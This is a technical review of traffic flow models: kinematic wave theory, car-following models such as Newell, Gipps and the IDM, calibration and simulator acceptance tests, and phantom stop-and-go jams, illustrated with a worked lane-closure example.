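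Daganzo shows that an update rule based only on the sending cell matches the LWR equation as long as density varies smoothly. But under that rule, cars waiting at a red light would stay put after it turned green. He chose a rule that uses both the sending and receiving cells because it also handles jumps in density correctly. When backward waves are slower than free traffic, his rule spreads some jumps over several cells, though they move at the right speed.

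He also observes that the speed of backward waves affects where the queue stands but not when cars get through the bottleneck. On the test road, the 2,000th car after the closure passes the bottleneck at 30 minutes instead of 26 minutes and 40 seconds, whatever the wave speed. An operator who cares only about delay can therefore use a rough value for the wave speed, but the specification about the exit depends on it.

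### Tests against traffic counts

In 1955 Lighthill and Whitham wrote that the theory's predictions agreed qualitatively with experience, but that the extent of quantitative agreement was not yet known. Even the capacity in their main example was doubtful. They took it from the flow past a stopping point after a long line of traffic had started to move, which in theory equals the road's capacity. This gave about 4,700 vehicles an hour for a three-lane section of the Great West Road, but a footnote adds that Wardrop later considered 3,200 more typical. Lighthill and Whitham suspected that the cars had not filled all three lanes.

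A better test is to predict what happens between two detectors from the counts at each end. Gordon Newell published a simple way to do this in 1993. Let N(x, t) be the number of cars that have passed place x by time t. If x lies a distance d₁ downstream of the first detector and d₂ upstream of the second, then

$$N(x,t) = \min\left\{\, N_{\text{up}}\!\left(t - \frac{d_1}{v_f}\right),\;\; N_{\text{down}}\!\left(t - \frac{d_2}{w}\right) + k_j\,d_2 \right\}.$$

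The first term gives the count at x if traffic there is flowing freely, in which case the cars now at x passed the upstream detector one free-flow travel time ago. The second gives the count if x is in a queue, where conditions at the downstream detector reach x one backward-wave travel time later. The smaller count is the correct one.

Two detectors, one at the exit and one at the closure, are enough to estimate how many cars have passed a point 1 km upstream of the closure 30 minutes after it began. The count starts with the first car to reach the closure after the lane closed. The upstream term gives 2,295 cars. A backward wave takes 3 minutes to cover the kilometre, and 1,800 cars had passed the closure by minute 27, so the downstream term gives 1,800 + 360 = 2,160. The downstream term is smaller, so the point is in the queue. By minute 30, 2,000 cars have passed the closure, which leaves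 160 on the kilometre upstream of it and matches the density from the diagram.

Karen Smilowitz and Daganzo, in *Predictability of Time-Dependent Traffic Backups and Other Reproducible Traits in Experimental Highway Data*, ran a test of this kind on a congested 4-mile rural road in Orinda, California. They used the counts at the two ends to predict the delays and the number of vehicles between observers stationed along the road. The model worked well without recalibration on the day, even though driver behaviour seemed to differ between locations.

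That is encouraging, because the test road's specification is ultimately about the number of vehicles on a stretch of road. But the test gave the model the measured outflow at the downstream end. For a certificate, the outflow has to be assumed before the incident happens, and if a queue reduces it below 4,000, the model's predictions for everything upstream will also be wrong. The Orinda result supports the wave part of the theory but provides little evidence about how much traffic a bottleneck discharges.

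### How fast backward waves travel

The backward wave speed, 20 km/h on the test road, is one of the steadier quantities in traffic. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that stop-and-go waves move against the traffic at a relatively constant 10 to 20 km/h, depending on the location.

Until recently, records that showed every vehicle covered only short stretches of road, and detectors measure traffic only at fixed points. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, 276 cameras now cover 4.2 miles without a gap. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and gives approximate wave speeds behind three incidents in November 2022. The waves travelled backward at 20.3 km/h behind a severe rear-end crash, 20.1 km/h behind debris in one lane and 21.1 km/h behind a sideswipe. The speeds were very similar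 even though the crash disrupted traffic for an hour and a half and the debris for a few minutes.

Ji and colleagues analysed six mornings of data from the same cameras. For each vehicle, they marked the points where its speed fell below a threshold and rose above it again. They then linked neighbouring points into lines that trace the two edges of each wave. With a threshold of 15 mph (24 km/h), the average speeds of the edges were as follows.

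| Lane, from the inside | Edge where drivers slow down (km/h) | Edge where they speed up (km/h) | Slowing edges with a nearly constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 88.0% |
| 4 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 84.9% |

Across thresholds from 1 to 40 mph, the average wave speeds ranged from about 14 to 22 km/h. In every lane, fewer than half of the slowing edges kept a steady speed at the 40 mph threshold, which also picks up mild slowdowns. A single wave speed describes traffic well when it has almost stopped, but poorly when it has only become denser. The outer lanes were less regular, possibly because of the ramps.

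In almost every case, the edge where drivers slowed down moved faster than the edge where they sped up again, so the waves widened as they travelled. With a triangular diagram, both edges of a slow patch inside a queue would travel at the same speed. Waves also merged and split several times on their way upstream.

Some of the regularity may come from the method. Ji and colleagues first averaged the camera data over small boxes slanted to match a wave speed of 12.5 mph (20.1 km/h), which could pull the results towards that value. They also dropped waves that travelled less than half a mile, because their speeds looked random.

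The effect of this spread on the test road depends on whether the engineer has measured jam density or capacity. If jam density stays at 360, slower backward waves imply a less dense queue, and the specification fails at wave speeds below 17.3 km/h. It passes at all the average wave speeds in the table but fails at 15 km/h, the lower end of the range Treiber and colleagues call typical. If the engineer has measured a capacity of 6,000 instead, slower waves imply a denser queue, and the specification passes at every wave speed in the I-24 data. A verifier that varies only the wave speed therefore has to specify whether jam density or capacity is held fixed.

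### What the model leaves out

In the LWR model, cars change speed instantly, so a car reaching the tail of the queue on the test road goes straight from 100 km/h to 25 km/h. Lighthill and Whitham knew this was an idealisation and wrote that a real shock lasts not much longer than the time each driver needs to brake. Braking firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, would take about 7 seconds and 120 metres. Leaving this out hardly affects a prediction about an exit 3 km away, but it makes the model useless for a specification about rear-end collisions, which happen within those 120 metres.

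The LWR model also doesn't explain how small disturbances grow into stop-and-go waves, as they sometimes do on real roads. It predicts that a small disturbance in a uniform queue will travel backward without growing. Gloudemans and colleagues found that speeds behind the rear-end crash on Interstate 24 swung between 0 and 24 km/h about every two minutes, whereas the LWR model would have predicted a steady low speed.

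This may harm predictions of queue length less than it seems. Daganzo tried a version of his model in which drivers keep shorter gaps when traffic ahead is denser. A small change in the outflow then grew as it travelled back through the queue. Once the disturbance had passed, cars still reached each point when they would have without it. He concluded that such oscillations shouldn't add to delay unless they lead to stalled cars or other incidents. He presented these results as only qualitatively consistent with real traffic.

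### Giving speed its own equation

The usual way to add realism is to stop assuming that drivers are always at the speed the curve prescribes. Harold Payne and Whitham proposed models of this kind in the 1970s. Engineers call them second-order models because they have a second equation, for speed:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} + v\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x} = \frac{V(k) - v}{\tau} - \frac{c_0^2}{k}\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial x}.$$

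The left side is the driver's acceleration. The first term on the right brings the driver's speed towards V(k), the speed on the fundamental diagram, over a relaxation time τ. The second term makes the driver brake when density rises ahead, and the constant c₀ sets how strongly. Cars now take time to change speed, and for some values of the constants, small disturbances grow into waves.

In 1995 Daganzo objected that cars in this model could drive backwards. When a car is stationary (v = 0) at the tail of a queue, its acceleration is V(k)/τ minus the braking term. If density rises steeply enough there, the braking term exceeds V(k)/τ, and the car begins to reverse.

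His other complaint was that some disturbances in the model travel faster than the cars. Small disturbances move at v − c₀ and v + c₀, where v is the speed of the traffic. If v is 30 km/h and c₀ is 40 km/h, some disturbances overtake the cars at 70 km/h, so drivers in the model react to what is coming up behind them. Air behaves this way because its molecules collide from all sides, but real drivers react mostly to what is ahead.

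A partial defence of Payne's model is that small forward-moving disturbances in it die out on about the timescale τ. The argument over second-order models continued long enough to become the subject of a paper, *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem...* (2008). For a safety proof, the reversing cars seem the more serious fault, because they appear at the tail of a queue, which is the place the test road's specification is about.

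A. Aw and Michel Rascle published a repair in 2000, and Michael Zhang arrived at the same model independently. They replaced the braking term with a quantity that each driver carries along the road:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\big(v + p(k)\big) + v\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(v + p(k)\big) = 0,$$

where p(k) increases with density. Combined with the conservation of vehicles, this gives a driver's acceleration as

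$$k\,p'(k)\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}.$$

A driver now brakes only if the traffic ahead is slower, no matter how dense it is. A stationary car can't have slower traffic ahead unless that traffic is already reversing, so no car starts to move backwards. Disturbances travel at v or at v − kp′(k), and neither speed exceeds that of the cars.

Since v + p(k) stays constant for each driver, each driver in effect has their own curve of speed against density. Shimao Fan and Seibold (2012) describe the model as a generalisation of LWR with a family of fundamental diagrams instead of one. If all drivers have the same value of v + p(k), the family reduces to one curve and the model becomes LWR.

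This suggests another explanation for the scatter in measured diagrams. A group of drivers who leave long gaps forms a thin stretch of queue that moves forward with them. On the test road, the worst case would be cautious drivers arriving one after another for half an hour. This is much less likely than a few arriving in a row, but it would produce the same long queue as the lower edge of the band around the fundamental diagram. Ruling it out would take evidence about the order in which drivers enter the road, which flow-density plots do not contain.

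## Car-following models and the simulators built from them

The kinematic wave model takes the fundamental diagram as given, while a car-following model starts with a rule for how each driver sets speed or acceleration from the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of the two cars. Traffic simulators such as SUMO, Vissim and Aimsun apply a car-following rule to every car at every time step and add rules for changing lanes. Engineers test signal plans and ramp meters in these simulators, and researchers train AI controllers in them, so an error in the rule can end up in the controller.

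### Three rules for following a car

Newell's simplified model of 2002 may be the shortest rule that works. Each driver repeats the path of the car ahead, a fixed time τ later and a fixed distance d further back, unless the road is open:

$$x_n(t+\tau) = \min\left\{\, x_n(t) + v_f\,\tau,\;\; x_{n-1}(t) - d \,\right\}.$$

Here x_n is the position of car n, and car n − 1 is the car in front. On the test road, d, the length of road each car takes up in a standing queue, is 8.33 metres, and τ is 1.5 seconds. At 25 km/h the spacing between cars is then 8.33 + 1.5 × 6.94 = 18.75 metres, which gives 160 vehicles per kilometre across three lanes, the density of the queue behind the closure. A speed change travels backward through the traffic at d metres every τ seconds, or 20 km/h. If all drivers are identical, the rule is the kinematic wave model with a triangular diagram, applied to individual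 cars.

Peter Gipps's model of 1981 asks how fast a driver can go and still stop in time. The speed after one reaction time τ is the smaller of two values:

$$v(t+\tau) = \min\left\{\, v + 2.5\,a\tau\left(1-\frac{v}{V}\right)\sqrt{0.025+\frac{v}{V}},\;\; -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + b\left(2s - v\tau + \frac{v_\ell^2}{\hat b}\right)} \,\right\}.$$

The first value describes acceleration on an open road towards the desired speed V, where the parameter a sets how quickly the driver accelerates. The second comes from comparing stopping distances and is the highest speed at which the car can still stop within the gap s, which excludes a small distance that the driver keeps even at a standstill. The car ahead, at speed v_ℓ, brakes at a rate that the driver estimates as b̂. The driver reacts after τ, allows a further τ/2 for safety, and then brakes at b. If b and b̂ are equal, the time gap in steady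 following is 1.5τ. Gipps used a reaction time of two thirds of a second, which gives a time gap of one second.

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. It sets the acceleration directly:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

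The driver accelerates towards the desired speed v₀ and brakes when the actual gap s is small compared with the desired gap s\*. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum gap s₀, the time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an extra distance when the driver is closing on the car ahead at speed Δv. The published values are 120 km/h for v₀, 1.6 seconds for T, 2 metres for s₀, 0.73 m/s² for the maximum acceleration a and 1.67 m/s² for the comfortable deceleration b.

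Suppose a driver at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) is 60 metres behind a car doing 80 km/h. The desired gap is 2 + 44.4 + 69.9 = 116.3 metres, almost twice the actual one, and the acceleration is

$$0.73 \times \left[1 - 0.48 - (116.3/60)^2\right] = 0.73 \times (-3.24) \approx -2.4 \ \text{m/s}^2.$$

That is firm braking. If the car ahead were also doing 100 km/h, the result would be −0.06 m/s², and the driver would hardly need to brake.

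### From the driver to the fundamental diagram

In steady traffic, nobody accelerates and everyone drives at the same speed. Setting the acceleration and Δv to zero in the IDM gives the gap that drivers keep at each speed:

$$s_e(v) = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}.$$

Adding the length of a car, 5 metres, gives the spacing, and from that the density and flow.

| Speed (km/h) | Gap (m) | Density (veh/km per lane) | Flow (veh/h per lane) |
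|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.5 | 14 | 1,440 |
| 80 | 41.9 | 21 | 1,700 |
| 70 | 35.2 | 25 | 1,740 |
| 40 | 19.9 | 40 | 1,610 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 63 | 1,260 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 143 | 0 |

The result is a fundamental diagram with a rounded top. Treiber and colleagues show that raising the exponent from 4 towards infinity sharpens it into a triangle. The parameters a and b drop out of the calculation, but they affect how drivers respond to a disturbance, so an engineer can match the measured diagram exactly and still have badly wrong values for a and b.

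Drivers with the published values would get about 3,480 vehicles an hour through the test road's two open lanes, instead of 4,000. After 30 minutes the queue would be about 3.2 km long and would extend past the exit. The road is the same, but these drivers prefer a slightly longer gap.

### Fitting the rules to recorded drivers

Calibrating a car-following model means finding the parameters that best reproduce recorded driving. *Calibration and Validation of Microscopic Traffic Flow Models* (Brockfeld, Kühne and Wagner, 2004) used recordings from a 3 km test track in Japan, where nine cars with precise GPS followed a lead car for 15 to 30 minutes. The lead driver sped up and slowed down in waves, some of them like those at intersections. The experimenters repeated the experiment eight times and moved the drivers between cars so that driver order would not affect the results.

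Parameters fitted to one drive should also predict another, which is a harder test. In an earlier paper with the same title, Brockfeld and Wagner (2003) report errors of about 12 to 30 percent on this test, and sometimes 40 or 60 percent, much larger than the fitting errors. They suggest that the field may need much better models. Errors of 12 to 30 percent may instead be unavoidable with any model because drivers differ.

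Treiber and Kesting (2013), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, show that much also depends on how a model is fitted. They had recordings from an instrumented car that three drivers took through a German city. They fitted the IDM to one five-minute drive in two ways. The first compares the model's acceleration with the recorded acceleration at each moment. The second simulates a car following the recorded leader for the whole drive and compares the simulated gaps with the recorded ones.

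| IDM parameter | Matching accelerations | Simulating the whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap T (s) | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Comfortable deceleration b (m/s²) | 1.47 | 0.65 |

Treiber and Kesting consider the whole-drive method more reliable. Matching accelerations amplifies measurement noise and gives a reasonable score even to a model car that ignores its leader and never changes speed. But a 0.18-second difference in the time gap is large for a certificate. If everyone on the test road followed 0.18 seconds further back, the two open lanes would carry about 3,640 vehicles an hour, and the queue would pass the exit.

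With the whole-drive method, the typical gap error was 17 percent. Most other researchers also get errors of around 20 percent, whichever model they use. Treiber and Kesting therefore suggest also judging a model by other qualities, such as whether the fitted parameters are plausible. Another of their recordings contained only congested and stopped traffic, and the best fit gave that driver a desired speed of about 1,000 km/h, which nothing in the data ruled out. A model with this parameter would reproduce the recording well but fail as soon as the road cleared.

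The choice between comparing speeds and comparing distances travelled also matters. Suppose a simulated car goes 1 m/s too fast for the first ten seconds of a five-minute drive and then matches the real car's speed exactly. Its speed error over the drive is the same as if the mistake had come in the last ten seconds, but the early mistake leaves the car 10 metres out of place for almost the whole drive. Punzo and Montanino (2016), in *Speed or spacing?*, prove that an error measure reflects when mistakes happen if it uses a running total, such as distance travelled, instead of speed. For the same reason, they prefer cumulative vehicle counts to flows for whole streams of traffic.

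In the largest recent comparison, *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?* (2026), Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues fitted 800 variants of the IDM to each of 109 recorded trajectories from the US, Germany and Japan. They started from five base models and added reaction delays, perception errors, anticipation and adaptation to task difficulty. The overall error distributions of the five base models looked almost the same, but comparing the models on one trajectory at a time gave a clear ranking. A new version of the IDM was the best of the five on 57 trajectories and the worst on 3, while the original was best on 10 and worst on 44.

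However, the original IDM was the most robust of the five, meaning its accuracy depended least on which leader it followed. All these figures are errors on the same data used to fit the models, because the recordings were too short to reserve part of them for testing predictions. The German recordings averaged 40 seconds, whereas Treiber and Kesting recommend about 300.

Every model in that comparison is related to the IDM. FollowNet, a 2023 benchmark, also tests learned models, using more than 80,000 car-following episodes from five public datasets. A model trained by reinforcement learning predicted gaps more accurately than the IDM, and on most of the datasets it produced collisions less often than two neural networks trained to imitate drivers. A learned model can therefore fit the data better than the IDM but still lack its protection against collisions.

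### Different drivers and changing drivers

Some of the remaining error comes from differences between drivers, and some from drivers who change their behaviour during a trip. Treiber and Kesting describe a driver in Los Angeles who accelerated slowly after a traffic light turned green, although the road ahead was free. Later the driver let the gap to the car ahead shrink while speeding up, probably preparing for a lane change. Fitting the IDM to that stretch alone would give a negative time gap.

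In a queue of several hundred cars, differences between drivers mostly average out, but changes that affect all drivers at once do not. Treiber and Kesting mention that drivers use the road more efficiently in the morning rush hour than in the evening, when they are less alert. A model fitted to morning traffic would then be wrong in the same direction about almost every evening driver.

Researchers usually remove the data that are hardest to model before fitting a car-following model. *Speed dependent stochasticity capacitates Newell model for synchronized flow* (2016) fits a random version of Newell's model to 227 of 404 trajectories from a California freeway. It leaves out every car whose leader changed lanes and every recording shorter than 40 seconds. Punzo and colleagues excluded trucks and any case in which the driver or one of the three cars ahead changed lanes. Treiber and Kesting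 advise against calibrating on traffic at the onset of congestion.

These rules are sensible for estimating parameters, but the model is then calibrated to drivers who stay in lane behind others who do the same, in traffic that is not about to break down. On the test road, the outflow depends on drivers merging from three lanes into two just as a queue forms.

### Fitting the stream instead

An engineer can also fit a model's parameters to detector data rather than to the behavior of individual drivers. Brockfeld, Kühne and Wagner (2005) did this with loop data from a multilane freeway, which they simulated as a single lane, and obtained errors of 14 to 16 percent. *Towards a benchmarking of Microscopic Traffic Flow Models* (Brockfeld, Kühne and colleagues, 2003) predicted travel times on a one-lane rural road from the flows at its two ends, so the outflow was an input, as in the kinematic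 wave test in Orinda. The models with the fewest parameters did best.

In 2000, Treiber and colleagues simulated congestion on sections of German freeway up to 13 km long, using identical cars. They gave the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) only the flows and speeds at the two ends of each section, leaving out data from as many as eight detectors in between, and adjusted only the time gap T. The model qualitatively reproduced the patterns of congestion, including stop-and-go waves and congestion that stayed near a bottleneck.

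They also used T to create the bottlenecks. They raised it from 1.6 to 1.9 seconds for an uphill stretch, and for an incident that closed a lane near Frankfurt they raised it along 1 km of road while the incident lasted. The engineer sets the strength of the bottleneck, and the simulation then shows how congestion spreads from it. A certificate for the test road would therefore need a value for that strength from outside the simulation.

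A model that fits individual drivers well may not reproduce the traffic stream. Punzo and colleagues built simulated platoons from their fitted drivers and compared the platoons' capacity with published estimates for the three roads, where the estimates range from 1,250 to 1,700 vehicles an hour per lane. Their best base model matched the estimate for the Japanese road but gave too high a capacity for the other two. Two versions with delays, perception errors and anticipation matched all three well. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) instead fits a whole platoon behind one recorded leader, so that errors can pass from car to car as they would in a simulator.

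### Drivers that cannot crash

Many car-following models rule out rear-end collisions by construction. In Newell's model, a car always stays at least a distance d behind where its leader was a moment earlier. In Gipps's model, a driver always keeps enough room to stop, provided that the car ahead brakes no harder than the driver expects.

A car at speed v that is a distance s from a stationary obstacle must decelerate at v²/(2s) or more to stop in time. Treiber and colleagues show that the IDM driver brakes at roughly (v²/(2s))²/b, where b is the comfortable deceleration. The driver therefore brakes gently at first if the required deceleration is below b, and harder than necessary if it is above b, which brings the situation back under control.

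The IDM formula puts no upper limit on braking. A car doing 100 km/h that is 40 metres from a standing queue must brake at 9.6 m/s² to stop in time, which is about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. The IDM brakes at more than 50 m/s², over five times the acceleration of gravity, and the car stops. A simulator that capped braking at a realistic value would record a crash. But an IDM driver who always sees the queue from far away would rarely get that close at that speed, and inattention is one reason real drivers do.

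A simulator built on such a model will therefore produce no rear-end crashes, even with a bad controller, so some engineers look at near misses or hard braking instead. *Towards Formalization and Monitoring of Microscopic Traffic Parameters Using Temporal Logic* (Nour and Zaki, 2021) expresses safety rules in a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, then checks each car in a calibrated SUMO simulation of a highway against them. One rule is that no car may brake at 7.7 m/s² or harder. The method would work equally well on recorded trajectories. In a simulation, though, how often cars break this rule depends partly on the formula that controls their braking.

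Punzo and colleagues tried to make car-following models capable of error. They first simulated a lead vehicle braking to a standstill at 9 m/s² and identified the model variants that never crashed, whatever their parameters. Then they ran all the variants behind recorded lead vehicles, using the calibrated parameters. Most variants had at least one rear-end collision every 1,000 km, about 10,000 times the rate on the largest Italian motorway network.

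Better calibration of the usual kind may not help, because the recordings contain practically no crashes. The parameters that most affect the fit also most affect collisions, so improving either can make the other worse. Letting drivers look up to three cars ahead improved the fit of the best family of models by 20 percent but raised its collision rate roughly tenfold. A verifier that needs a crash probability can't get it from either kind of simulator.

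### How agencies accept a simulator

Before a road agency relies on a simulation, it usually compares simulated traffic counts with measured ones. The standard measure is the GEH statistic, after Geoffrey E. Havers, who devised it in London in the 1970s. For a simulated flow M and a counted flow C, both in vehicles per hour,

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(M-C)^2}{M+C}}.$$

The GEH formula balances absolute and relative error, because a difference of 100 vehicles an hour matters on a side street but hardly at all on a motorway. The usual requirement is a GEH below 5 on at least 85 percent of the road links that have traffic counts.

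Suppose a simulation of the test road gives an outflow of 4,000 vehicles an hour from the two open lanes, and a count on a day with a similar closure gives 3,700. Then

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 300^2}{7{,}700}} \approx 4.8,$$

and the link passes. With the real outflow of 3,700, the queue has a density of 175 vehicles per kilometre and its tail moves back at 6.2 km/h, so it reaches the exit after 29 minutes. The simulation predicts that the specification holds with 800 metres to spare. An error within the accepted limit is large enough to reverse the verdict.

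Counts also don't distinguish free traffic from congested traffic. A flow of 4,000 vehicles an hour on three lanes may mean 40 vehicles per kilometre at 100 km/h or 160 at 25 km/h, and a simulation that matches the flow with the wrong density and speed still has a GEH of zero. If 15 percent of the links are allowed to fail, the link that matters to the safety claim can be one of them.

The US Federal Highway Administration's 2004 microsimulation guidelines include an example set of criteria from Wisconsin that covers some of this. The criteria combine the GEH limit with a requirement that most travel times be within 15 percent of the measured ones. They also require queues at bottlenecks to look right to the analyst, which is a weak test of the quantity that the test road's specification concerns.

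The 2019 update of the guidelines is stricter. The analyst groups days with similar demand, weather and incidents and picks a representative day from each group. The simulation must then follow that day's measurements over time, with about 95 percent of its values within roughly two standard deviations of the observed ones and further limits on the average error. This comes closer to what a verifier needs, because it accounts for variation in traffic and checks the timing of congestion. But it still compares the simulation with days when the new controller was not running, and the test is easier to pass on a road where traffic varies widely from day to day.

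### When the drivers change

Even a perfect calibration describes only the drivers who were on the road when the data were recorded. Researchers still use the NGSIM recordings, made in California in 2005. Since then, many cars have gained adaptive cruise control, which holds a time gap that the driver selects. Gloudemans and colleagues argue that even a small number of automated vehicles can directly affect overall traffic flow.

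In a field test that Steven Shladover and colleagues at Berkeley reported in 2012, drivers could choose among gaps of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds. They used the shortest about 50 percent of the time, the middle one 19 percent and the longest 31 percent. The average is 1.5 seconds, the same as on the test road, so drivers like these would hardly change its capacity. But a different mix of settings could. If one car in eight on the test road held a gap of 2.2 seconds and everyone else stayed at 1.5, the two open lanes would carry about 3,810 vehicles an hour, and the queue would just reach the exit within the half hour. This estimate includes only the effect of the longer gaps, not any effect on stop-and-go waves.

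Calibration methods may also have to change for cars with adaptive cruise control. The usual advice for human drivers is to match the gap, but *Is calibration of car-following model on spacing enough for autonomous vehicles?* (Zheng, Makridis and Kouvelas, 2022) questions whether that is sufficient for these cars.

Robotaxis raise a further difficulty because all the cars in a company's fleet can run the same driving software, so one update can change the whole fleet's following distance overnight. A certificate would need to state the share of automated cars it allows and the range of gaps they may keep, and it would lapse if traffic fell outside either limit.

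Checking those limits requires continuous measurement. The Interstate 24 cameras cover about 230 million vehicle-miles of travel a year, enough to detect a drift in the average gap between cars. But they record only the cars' paths, not whether a person or a computer is controlling the gap.

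## Phantom jams: when small disturbances grow

A phantom jam is a stop-and-go wave that arises without a crash, a lane closure or any other visible cause. The kinematic wave model cannot produce one, but car-following models can if drivers take time to adjust their speed.

### How a dip in speed grows or fades

Suppose a line of cars is moving at 25 km/h and one driver slows by 1 km/h for a few seconds. The driver behind reacts only after the gap has begun to shrink, and has to drop below the speed of the car ahead to restore it. Each following driver slows even more for the same reason, until eventually a car stops. If drivers respond quickly enough, each one slows a little less than the one ahead, and the disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink in this way.

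The optimal velocity model, which Masako Bando and colleagues published in 1995, gives a simple test for this. The acceleration of car n is

$$\frac{dv_n}{dt} = \alpha\,\big[V(s_n) - v_n\big].$$

Here v_n is the car's speed and s_n is its spacing, measured from its front bumper to that of the car ahead. V(s) is the speed the driver wants at that spacing. It carries the same information as the fundamental diagram, since density is one divided by spacing. The sensitivity α is how fast the driver corrects the speed, so 1/α is roughly the driver's response time. Steady traffic is unstable if

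$$V'(s) > \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

where V′(s) is the slope of V, or how much faster the driver wants to go for each extra metre of spacing. Traffic becomes unstable when drivers want large speed changes but make them slowly.

The condition comes from following a small, regular oscillation in speed from one car to the next. If its angular frequency is ω, each driver multiplies its size by

$$G = \frac{\alpha V'}{\sqrt{(\alpha V' - \omega^2)^2 + \alpha^2\omega^2}}.$$

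G is greater than 1 when ω² is less than α(2V′ − α), and such frequencies exist only if V′ exceeds α/2. In that case, slow oscillations grow and fast ones die out.

In the queue on the test road, spacing is 8.33 metres plus 1.5 seconds times the speed, so V′ is 1/1.5, or 0.67 per second. The table shows what happens to a 1 km/h dip in speed, part of an oscillation that repeats every 20 seconds, as it passes from car to car, for two kinds of driver.

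| | Quick drivers | Slow drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, 1/α | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| α/2 (per second) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| V′ (per second) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Result | Stable | Unstable |
| Change in the dip per car | −4% | +18% |
| Dip after 10 cars | 0.7 km/h | 5.3 km/h |
| Dip after 20 cars | 0.5 km/h | Standstill |

For the twentieth slow driver, the formula gives a drop in speed of 28 km/h, which is more than the queue's speed. The formula holds only for small disturbances, so this result means only that cars stop at around the twentieth driver.

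On the open road, a driver with nobody close ahead doesn't adjust speed to the exact spacing, so V′ is zero and traffic is stable. Instability begins at the density where drivers start responding to the car in front.

Traffic in this example is stable only if drivers' response time is 0.75 seconds or less. Few drivers could keep that up, so the model makes nearly all congestion unstable. It overstates the instability because its drivers ignore the speed of the car ahead. An extension from 2001, the full velocity difference model, adds an acceleration of λ times the difference in speed between the two cars, and the condition for instability becomes V′ > α/2 + λ. If λ is at least 0.42 per second, traffic is stable even with the slow drivers.

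Like a and b in the Intelligent Driver Model, α and λ do not affect the fundamental diagram, so a verifier needs separate evidence about how drivers respond to changes.

### Cars on a ring

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues tested the idea in Japan and published the result in 2008. They put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track with no ramps or signals and asked the drivers to hold about 30 km/h. Traffic flowed evenly at first, but small differences in speed grew, and a cluster of stopped cars formed and moved backward at about 20 km/h, much like the waves on motorways. According to Ji and colleagues, this was the first experiment to show that driving behaviour can produce such waves without a bottleneck.

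A later series of experiments in the Nagoya Dome varied the density by using between 10 and 40 cars. Jams formed at high densities, and traffic kept flowing freely at low ones. At an intermediate density, there were signs that smooth flow could last for a while before breaking down. These results support the idea that jams form above a threshold density, although a single threshold doesn't explain the intermediate case.

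In 2016 Raphael Stern and colleagues repeated the ring test in Arizona, using one of the 22 cars, or 4.5 percent of the traffic, to damp the wave. Either a computer or a trained driver controlled that car's speed. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes how the car damped the wave by holding a steadier speed and letting a gap open in front of it, which absorbed the stopping and starting of the cars ahead.

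The set-up made waves more likely. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* explains that the experimenters told drivers to drive safely but also to try to close any widening gap. On a ring, a disturbance also keeps coming back to the driver who started it. The 22 cars on the 230-metre ring had a density of 96 per kilometre, compared with 53 per kilometre per lane in the test road's queue. The experiments show that phantom jams can happen, but not how often freeway drivers cause them.

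### Cruise control can make it worse

Adaptive cruise control can also amplify disturbances, even though it never gets distracted. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, George Gunter and colleagues (2020) tested seven 2018 car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted a model with a response delay to each car's behaviour and found that all seven amplified disturbances.

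They then drove eight cars of one of these models in a line. A 6 mph drop in speed at the front grew to 25 mph at the back, where the last car's cruise control disengaged. The drop grew by an average of about 23 percent per following car, slightly more than with the slow drivers in the table.

Seven models from one year are a small sample, and manufacturers can change the software. But a certificate that covers only human drivers would omit this source of waves, and cars of the same model share the fault.

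### The waves on Interstate 24

Daniel Work, who helps lead the camera project on Interstate 24, said in Route Fifty's *Why am I stuck in traffic?* that nobody knew before the cameras whether phantom jams were rare or daily events. He said the team was now seeing "20 waves in a three-hour window every morning".

The number of waves depends heavily on how a wave is defined. Ji and colleagues count each connected patch of traffic moving below a chosen speed as one wave. Their results for the innermost lane on six days in 2022 were as follows.

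| Day | Average speed (km/h) | Waves below 8 km/h | Waves below 24 km/h | Waves below 64 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November | 59 | 84 | 61 | 35 |
| 28 November | 59 | 67 | 70 | 35 |
| 29 November | 44 | 160 | 105 | 31 |
| 30 November | 44 | 165 | 87 | 50 |
| 1 December | 48 | 142 | 84 | 47 |
| 2 December | 62 | 84 | 36 | 41 |

Days with slower traffic generally had more waves. At the highest speed threshold, the count falls on most days because neighbouring slow patches merge. Splitting also affects the count. The 61 waves on 22 November had 170 separate edges where drivers slowed down. Work's figure is much lower, probably because it includes only the larger waves. A specification that limits the number of waves would have to fix the speed threshold, the lane and the treatment of merged waves, or an operator could meet it by changing the definition.

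In a time-space diagram, the waves appear as diagonal stripes that run against the direction of traffic, merging and splitting, and a single car's path looks like a staircase. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) reports one trip across the site in summer 2024 that passed through eight waves in 6.3 km and took 13 minutes, so the driver met a new slowdown about every 100 seconds. On some other days, trips met only one or two waves.

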